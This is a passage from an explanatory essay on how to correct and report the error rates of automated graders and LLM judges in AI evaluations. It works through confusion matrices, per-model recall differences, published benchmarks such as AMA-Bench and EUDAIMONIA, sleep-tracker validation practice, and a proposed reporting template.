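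*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted the method to search engines, where people rate how relevant each result is. The adapted version needed as few as 100 queries with human labels, along with 10,000 without them.

Subtracting the average error works only if the labeled sample has the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the cases being measured. Suppose the 200 human-labeled answers came from an older, stronger model that was 90 percent correct. The judge would mark 93.9 percent of that sample correct, so its average error would be only 3.9 points. Subtracting 3.9 from the weaker model's 87.6 percent would give 83.7 percent, but its true accuracy is 60 percent. Rogan and Gladen's correction would still give 60 percent because it uses the judge's recalls, not its average error.

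Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason. In their simulations, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed accurate when the labelled and judged sets had different mixes. But they kept the recalls constant, as the correction assumes, so the result can't show how it performs on real judges whose recalls vary.

An evaluator who can label a random sample of the responses being scored should therefore use tuned prediction-powered inference. Rogan and Gladen's correction is useful when the labels come from a set with a different mix of cases, if there is good evidence that the measure's recall for each category is the same in that set as in the responses being scored.

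### Recalls that differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether recalls carry over from one model to another. Two LLM judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to maths and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. This table gives the factor R₁ + R₀ − 1 for each combination:

| Subject | Judge | Factor on Gemma 3's answers | Factor on Qwen 2.5's answers |
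|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

On biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. For Mistral Large, the 95 percent interval for the factor included zero, so its verdicts on those answers may have carried no information, in which case no correction could recover Gemma 3's score from them.

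When Fiedler corrected both models with one shared set of recalls, one comparison came out in the wrong direction with high confidence. An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A is 60 percent correct, and the judge's recall is 95 percent on its correct answers and 40 percent on its mistakes. Model B is better, at 65 percent, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so the judge's recall on them is 60 percent.

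| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Judge reports | 81% | 75.8% | −5 points |
| Corrected with A's recalls | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Corrected with each model's own recalls | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The uncorrected scores rank the models wrongly, and the shared correction makes the false difference almost three times as large by dividing it by 0.35. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was also less accurate than no correction when the models' factors differed enough.

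Fiedler recommends reporting the factor for each model and the difference between the factors, both with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. But sharing may still be wrong if the interval includes zero, since a small sample gives a wide interval. This check requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

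*Skewed Score* (2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a broader way to look for such differences. The method fits one statistical model to human and automated scores together, predicting each score from the grader and the response being graded. One term in the statistical model can measure how much higher or lower the automated grader scores than people do. Others can measure whether it favours longer responses or responses written by the same language model it uses. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

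This can show an evaluator why a grader's error changes from one model to the next, which a single pair of recalls can't. For example, if the grader favours long answers, it will score a wordy new model too high even if the mix of right and wrong answers hasn't changed. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to set up the analysis but not how large these biases are in real graders. The institute has released the statistical models in an open-source package called HiBayes.

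### Impossible and uninformative results

Sometimes a corrected share is obviously wrong. Suppose ventilated patients are asleep for half of the night and the actigraph reports 79 percent. Correcting that with the recalls for all the intensive-care patients, 65.5 and 76.1 percent, gives 132 percent asleep. This impossible result shows that the recalls don't fit ventilated patients. Wrong recalls that gave 70 percent would be harder to notice.

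Too few labels can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the products and films that language models recommended were in a catalogue. People had labelled only three items that were missing from the film catalogue, so one of the two recalls was based on three cases. Three of the four corrected shares fell below zero. A share can't be negative, but replacing these with zero would not make the estimates more reliable.

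The correction also fails when a measure rarely detects the category. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that found about 20 percent of the defects in conversations with AI agents. On one set of conversations it reported no defects, and the formula can't turn zero into a positive number. If such a judge reported defects in 10 percent of cases, the true share could be from 29 to 56 percent. The lower figure assumes recalls of 22 percent for defects and 95 percent for everything else, and the upper figure assumes 18 and 100 percent. The paper presents this range as a rough illustration, because it measured recall for types of defect and not for single turns of a conversation.

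Even a good correction changes only the total and leaves the grade of each answer as it was. Suppose the judge with recalls of 96 percent on correct answers and 25 percent on wrong ones grades 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It rejects 124 answers, and the correction raises the estimate of wrong answers to about 400. Only 100 of the rejected answers are wrong, however. The other 300 wrong answers are still marked correct, and a developer who wants to find them has to read the 876 answers that the judge accepted or use a better judge.

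## Write and read the agreement statement in an AI evaluation report

An evaluator may know a lot about a grader's errors, but readers know only what is in the report, which may be a single percentage. The evaluator has to choose figures that support the report's claims, and readers have to work out what those figures imply.

### What 92 percent leaves open

Suppose a report states that its grader agreed with human labels on 92 percent of 300 outputs, and that people found policy violations in 30 of them. The grader made 24 errors, but the statement doesn't show which kind. Here are three graders that fit it equally well:

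| | Misses only | Both kinds of error | False alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found, of 30 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged, of 270 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Recall of violations | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Precision of a flag | 100% | 60% | 56% |
| Violation rate reported (true rate 10%) | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A company could use the third grader as a first filter and have people read the 54 outputs it flags instead of all 300. The first grader, used the same way, would let four out of five violations through. Only the second grader reports the right violation rate, because its errors cancel out. A program that never flagged anything would agree with people on 90 percent of the outputs.

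The mix of cases affects the lowest possible recall. With D disagreements and V true violations, recall is at least 1 − D/V, or zero if D is larger than V. Here the minimum is 1 − 24/30, or 20 percent. If 150 of the 300 outputs had been violations, recall with the same 24 disagreements would be at least 84 percent. If the report leaves out the mix, recall could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

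### Working back to the missing counts

A confusion matrix for two labels has four counts, so a reader can rebuild it from any four figures that don't duplicate one another. Sample size, the true share of violations s, overall agreement A and kappa κ are usually enough. Chance agreement c and the share of outputs that the grader flagged, p, are then

c = (A − κ) / (1 − κ)

p = (1 − s − c) / (1 − 2s).

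For the first grader, chance agreement c is (0.92 − 0.31) / 0.69 = 0.884, and the share of outputs it flagged, p, is (0.9 − 0.884) / 0.8 = 0.02. It flagged 6 outputs, while people found 30 violations, so it had 24 more misses than false alarms. It made 24 errors in total, so all of them were misses. The method fails when exactly half of the cases are violations, because chance agreement is then 50 percent however many cases the grader flags.

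### AMA-Bench: a full matrix for one model

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, save their readers this work by printing the matrix. Their benchmark tests how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions, such as a session of web browsing or a coding task. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, reads each question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and replies only "yes" or "no". To check it, people labelled 300 answers, 50 from each of six kinds of task:

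| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| People: incorrect | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Total | 197 | 103 | 300 |

The 92.67 percent agreement is almost the same as in the invented example, but it is much better evidence because calling every answer correct would have scored only 68.3 percent, and kappa is 0.83. The paper reports 92.7 percent recall and 96.5 percent precision for "correct". A reader can calculate from the counts that the judge recognised 92.6 percent of the incorrect answers, and that 15 of the 103 answers it rejected were right. The judge marked 65.7 percent of the sample correct, which is 2.7 points too low.

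The paper doesn't report how often the human annotators agreed with each other. At least two of them labelled every answer and a third settled disagreements, so the data for that figure exist.

It is less clear whether the result carries over to other models, because GPT-5.2 wrote all 300 answers. The paper's main comparison is between memory systems that write their answers with Qwen3-32B, the same model as the judge. Any bias toward its own style would probably raise all of those systems' scores together without changing their order. It could matter more when the benchmark compares Qwen3-32B, at 51.8 percent, with GPT-5.2, at 72.3 percent.

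Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of bias by repeating the comparison with other models writing the answers, and they state that the systems kept the same order. Their own system, AMA-Agent, came first every time. But HippoRAG2 dropped from second with Qwen3-32B to fifth of six with GPT-5-mini, which they tested on a different set of questions.

They have better evidence than agreement for the ranking. They gave six memory systems to the same agent and measured how often it completed its tasks in two environments, a text adventure and a set of database problems. In the text adventure, the success rates put the six systems in the same order as the question scores. In the database problems, only one neighbouring pair swapped places. The environments determine whether the agent succeeds, so this check doesn't depend on the judge.

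The paper also compares Qwen3-32B with four other judges on "the same 300-instance human-validated sample" and reports agreement of 92.8, 91.8, 88.8 and 84.7 percent. Only the last of these is possible with 300 answers. For example, 278 matches would be 92.7 percent and 279 would be 93.0, so no whole number of matches gives 92.8. Some verdicts may have been missing. A percentage that fails this check is a good reason to ask how many cases the evaluator counted.

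### EUDAIMONIA: agreement for each rule, but no matrix

*EUDAIMONIA* reports almost the opposite set of figures. For the first check of its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it gives 86.7 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.71, and the agreement between people, 88.9 percent. It doesn't give the share of violations in that sample, so a reader can't work out the confusion matrix.

The two figures still limit what the judge's recall of violations could be. If all its errors were false alarms, its recall would be 100 percent. If all its errors were missed violations, people would have found violations in about 41 percent of the comparisons and the judge would have missed a third of them. Recall is therefore between about 67 and 100 percent, a wide range for a benchmark whose main result is a violation rate.

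A second study gives much more detail. Six annotators, again in pairs, labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each of the nine behaviours that the benchmark forbids. Each cell shows agreement, then kappa:

| Forbidden behaviour | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 95% / 0.90 | 97.5% / 0.95 |
| Claiming emotions | 85% / 0.68 | 92.5% / 0.84 |
| Speaking as one of the humans ("we") | 95% / 0.90 | 87.5% / 0.75 |
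| Prolonging the conversation | 95% / 0.90 | 82.5% / 0.66 |
| Imitating casual human speech | 75% / 0.47 | 82.5% / 0.65 |
| Failing to disclose that it is an AI | 80% / 0.59 | 80% / 0.59 |
| Replacing human relationships | 85% / 0.63 | 77.5% / 0.53 |
| Deferring to the user's mistakes | 80% / 0.57 | 70% / 0.42 |
| Flattery | 90% / 0.76 | 70% / 0.44 |
| All nine | 86.7% / 0.73 | 82.2% / 0.65 |

Only this breakdown shows that the judge is excellent on invented biographies and poor on flattery, where people agree with each other much more often than with the judge. Flattery is also the most common category, at 18.7 percent of the benchmark's checks. Weighting the nine rows by their share of the benchmark lowers the overall figure slightly, to 81 percent.

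The flattery row shows that the errors were mostly in one direction. Agreement of 70 percent and a kappa of 0.44 imply chance agreement of about 46 percent. Chance agreement can fall below 50 percent only if one side called more than half of the responses flattering and the other called fewer than half flattering. For it to be as low as 46 percent, the two shares have to be at least 25 points apart. With 12 disagreements in 40 comparisons, at least 11 must have been in the same direction.

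The judge's flattery rate on this sample was therefore wrong by 25 to 30 points, but the published figures don't show whether it was too high or too low. Across the 26 models in the benchmark, the judge found flattery in 54 percent of the relevant checks. With a matrix for the 20 sampled responses, readers would know whether to suspect that this figure is too high or too low, though the sample is too small to justify adjusting it by 25 to 30 points.

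### What a second judge can and can't add

The *EUDAIMONIA* team also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge all of the models' responses again. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation between rankings of at least 0.96 for every pair of judges. The violation rates themselves changed a good deal:

| Judge | Grok-4.7 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
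| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 19.5% | 28.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 41.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 19.2% | 29.3% | 62.5% |

The paper rightly concludes that nobody should compare rates from different judges. A developer who measured a new model at 30 percent with GPT-5.4 might think it slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.5, even though GPT-5.4 would put Claude Opus 5.5 eleven points higher. An agreement statement therefore has to name the judge and its version.

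The team revised its instructions until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched the team's own reading of each rule, so the other judges may disagree partly because the instructions were fitted to one model.

Judges can also agree closely with one another but not with people. On flattery, the three judges had kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 with one another, among the highest for any of the nine behaviours, but only 0.33 to 0.44 with people. An evaluator who had compared the judges only with one another would have listed flattery among the most reliable labels.

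DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn in general terms, in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, that judges that share a bias can agree with each other and all be inaccurate. They propose a series of checks for choosing a judge before any expert has labelled anything. They tried the checks on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, with 200 test scenarios, five judges and seven measures of quality. Two judges that run on local computers passed on six of the seven measures, because their agreement with two commercial judges was not statistically significantly different from the commercial judges' agreement with each other.

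A small sample makes that test easier to pass because wide intervals hide real differences. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence. They also say that no dental hygiene expert has graded the responses and that only expert grading could validate a judge. Their agreement statement is honest, but it supports only the choice of which judges to show to experts.

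### The three papers against one checklist

| | Zhao and colleagues | *EUDAIMONIA* | DeShong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 92.67% agreement | 86.7%, then 82.2% | Two judges pass on six of seven measures |
| Sample | 300 answers | 90 responses, then 180 | 200 scenarios |
| Mix by human labels | 68.3% correct | Not given | No human labels |
| Confusion matrix | Yes | No | Not possible |
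| Recall of each label | One given, the other follows from the matrix | Not given, but agreement for each behaviour | Not possible |
| Agreement between people | Not given | 88.9%, then 86.7% | Not possible |
| Other models | Human labels for GPT-5.2 only | Responses from six models in the second study, with no separate results | Two small models, no human labels |
| Other judges | Four, on the sample | Two, on all responses | Five |

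All three papers report more than a headline figure. Several other papers from 2026 also report the figures that matter for their claims. For example, *Blind Men and the Elephant* gives the judge's agreement with people for each model, and the study of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan gives recall and precision for "Expressing". These are all research papers with room for appendices, and a handful of them can't show how often AI developers publish only a percentage in the system cards for new models.

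The table shows that evaluators choose to include different things. Zhao and colleagues print the matrix but leave out human agreement, while *EUDAIMONIA* reports human agreement but leaves out the matrix. Each team had the data to report both, and a shared format would have added a few lines to either paper.

### How sleep research standardised its reports

Sleep researchers have had such a format since 2021, when Menghini and colleagues published their framework for testing trackers. It comes with free code, which SRI hosts and explains. The code starts from a table with one row per epoch, giving the person, the device's label and the reference label. Both recordings must cover the same time in bed, use the same epoch length and have no missing labels. From this table, the researcher produces:

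- each person's error in total sleep time, time to fall asleep, wakefulness after that and, if the device reports them, minutes in each stage
- the mean error and limits of agreement for each quantity, with intervals for both
- a test for proportional bias, in which the error changes with the true value
- a confusion matrix for all stages
- accuracy, recall and its counterpart for all other epochs, for each stage and each person.

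In SRI's sample data, the test for proportional bias gives a slope of −1.03 for REM sleep. For each extra minute of true REM sleep, the device's reading minus the true value falls by about a minute, so if one person has an hour more REM sleep than another, the device gives both nearly the same figure. The sample is small and the interval is wide, from −1.77 to −0.28, but all of it is below zero.

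The confusion matrix can either pool everyone's epochs or average each person's percentages. The results can differ a lot, and the same choice arises with AI models. If a judge finds 80 of model A's 100 violations and 2 of model B's 10, its recall is 75 percent when the cases are pooled but 50 percent when averaged over the two models. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Framework for Sleep Stage Scoring in Wearable Sleep Trackers and Monitors*, argue that averaging across participants may overstate a tracker's agreement, because most of the night is sleep and people differ. A report can print both versions to avoid having to choose between them.

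Herberger and colleagues ran the framework's code in their test of finger rings, and *Predicting Sleep and Sleep Stage in Children Using Actigraphy and Heartrate* used it too. The industry has its own standard, CTA's *Performance Criteria and Testing Protocols for Features in Sleep Tracking*. According to *A narrative review on in-flight use of consumer sleep technologies*, a 2022 article in the journal *Sleep Health* recommended the term "performance evaluation" because "validation" implies that the device and the reference agree. The same article includes a template for presenting the results.

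A common format doesn't guarantee careful conclusions. Miller and colleagues followed a standardised framework but overstated how well two of the six devices measured total sleep time. They printed the errors for each device, so readers can check that conclusion and disagree with it.

The field has not settled on one approach either. In the letter *Toward better evaluation of consumer sleep technologies*, de Zambotti, Vallat and colleagues (2025) complain of inconsistent methods and missing details, and describe many standardisation efforts as fragmented and little used. Four of the letter's five authors work for Oura, whose ring is one of the products under test, and some of their complaints concern studies that made the ring look bad. Their request that every study state the device's generation, software version and algorithm is still sensible. These details are easy to get wrong. The letter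 itself calls the ring in one study an Oura Gen3 in one paragraph and an Oura Ring 4 in another, though the researchers collected their data in 2022 and the Ring 4 came out in 2024.

AI evaluation has good methods for separate parts of the job. Lee and colleagues provide intervals for corrected scores, He and colleagues provide a fair human baseline, and Fiedler provides a way to check whether a judge's recalls differ between models. DeShong and colleagues looked for a procedure that combines the checks an evaluator can make before expert review and found none, so they wrote one. Neither their paper nor AMA-Bench nor EUDAIMONIA presents its agreement figures in a common format like the one for sleep trackers.

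### A template

The sleep framework translates fairly directly, with models in place of people and responses in place of epochs. The table below fills in the resulting template for the second of the three invented graders, which made 12 errors of each kind. The 300 outputs it graded now come from three models.

| What to report | The 92 percent example |
|---|---|
| Claims that depend on the grader | Overall violation rate; comparison of models A, B and C |
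| Grader | Model and version, date of use, full instructions |
| Sample | 300 outputs, 100 drawn at random from each model |
| Unusable verdicts | None |
| Human labels | Two people labelled every output, then settled their differences |
| Agreement between people | 95% before settling, kappa 0.74 |
| Mix | 30 violations, 270 acceptable outputs |
| Confusion matrix | 18 violations found, 12 missed; 12 acceptable outputs flagged, 258 passed |
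| Overall agreement | 92%, kappa 0.56 (never flagging anything: 90%) |
| Recall, with 95% interval | Violations 60% (42–75%); acceptable outputs 96% (92–97%) |
| Precision of a flag | 60% (42–75%) |
| Violation rate by grader and by people | All 10% and 10%; A 9% and 5%; B 10% and 10%; C 11% and 15% |
| Not tested | Any other model |

The per-model results change the interpretation most. The grader's overall rate is exactly right, but its labels put models A and C two points apart, while human labels put them ten points apart. The sleep framework's test would also show this problem, because the grader's error goes from +4 points at a true rate of 5 percent to −4 points at 15 percent, a slope of −0.8. With 100 outputs per model, chance could account for some of that, so an evaluator would want more labels before attributing the pattern to the grader. Either way, these data don't justify using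 the grader to compare the models.

Unusable verdicts should have their own row because evaluators have to decide how to count them. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge marked 109 of GPT-6 Astra's replies, or 3.5 percent of its checks, as continuing the user's text instead of answering it. *EUDAIMONIA* counted these as non-violations. Counting them all as violations would have raised the model's rate from 19.2 to 22.7 percent. The model would still have come second, which readers can verify only because the paper reports how many of these replies there were.

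The table can go in an appendix. In the main text, the 92 percent statement might become:

> The grader found 18 of 30 violations and wrongly flagged 12 of 270 acceptable outputs. Its overall violation rate matched the human rate of 10 percent, but its rate was four percentage points too high for model A and four too low for model C. We therefore compare the models using human labels.

The first of those sentences is hardly longer than the original statement, and it contains the whole matrix. A reader can use it to calculate the 92 percent, kappa, both recalls and the precision. If the report merges several kinds of violation under one label, it should list them here, because merging can only raise agreement.

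### Objections to fuller reporting

Human labels are expensive, especially when they require experts, but most of the template needs no new ones. Anyone who can calculate overall agreement already has the matrix, and anyone who had two people label each case can calculate how well they agreed. Testing the grader on more models does require new labels. Two people labelling 100 outputs from one more model, at a minute each, would need a little over three hours in total, though dentists reading long case notes would need far longer. An evaluator who can't collect these labels can drop the claim that depends on them, for example by reporting a score for one model without ranking it against others.

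Screening judges first, as DeShong and colleagues suggest, also saves experts time, because they then check two candidates instead of five. The flattery result is a reason not to rely on screening alone.

A second objection is that figures for small categories are unstable and readers may take them too seriously. This is a fair point about *EUDAIMONIA*'s table, where 77.5 and 82.5 percent differ by two comparisons out of 40, too few to justify ranking the nine behaviours. But a pooled percentage doesn't strengthen the evidence about a rare category, and it hides how weak that evidence is. Printing counts and an interval solves most of the problem. If the sample contains three violations and the grader found two, the report can give the result as "two of three" and leave out the percentage.

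Some readers will want a single number whatever the appendix contains, and a busy official or customer may have good reason to. The evaluator can then report the number that fits the claim. For a ranking of models, that is the largest difference between the grader's errors on any two models. Overall agreement is rarely the right choice, and it is popular partly because an evaluator can calculate it without deciding what the grader is for.

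The last objection is that graders change so quickly that a careful study is out of date by the time it appears. Sleep researchers face the same problem. A comparison of seven trackers, cited by de Zambotti and colleagues, used data from 2017 to 2019 and came out in 2021, when several of the devices already had successors. Some manufacturers now let researchers lock a device's software for the length of a study.

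Retesting a changed measure is easier for AI evaluators than for people who test sensors, because a new judge can read stored responses, while an old recording can't show what a new sensor would have picked up. *EUDAIMONIA* compared three judges with the same human labels, without any further labelling. Testing a replacement judge on 300 stored responses takes 300 short requests, so a developer could rerun the whole template each time the judge changes.

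Stored labels become less representative as models change. The 300 answers in AMA-Bench all come from GPT-5.2, and a newer model will make different mistakes, perhaps ones that are harder to spot. If the developer has also adjusted the judge's instructions to match the stored labels, the agreement figure will be too high. Each new evaluation therefore needs at least some new labels on outputs from the model it scores, and the report should give results for the new and old labels separately.
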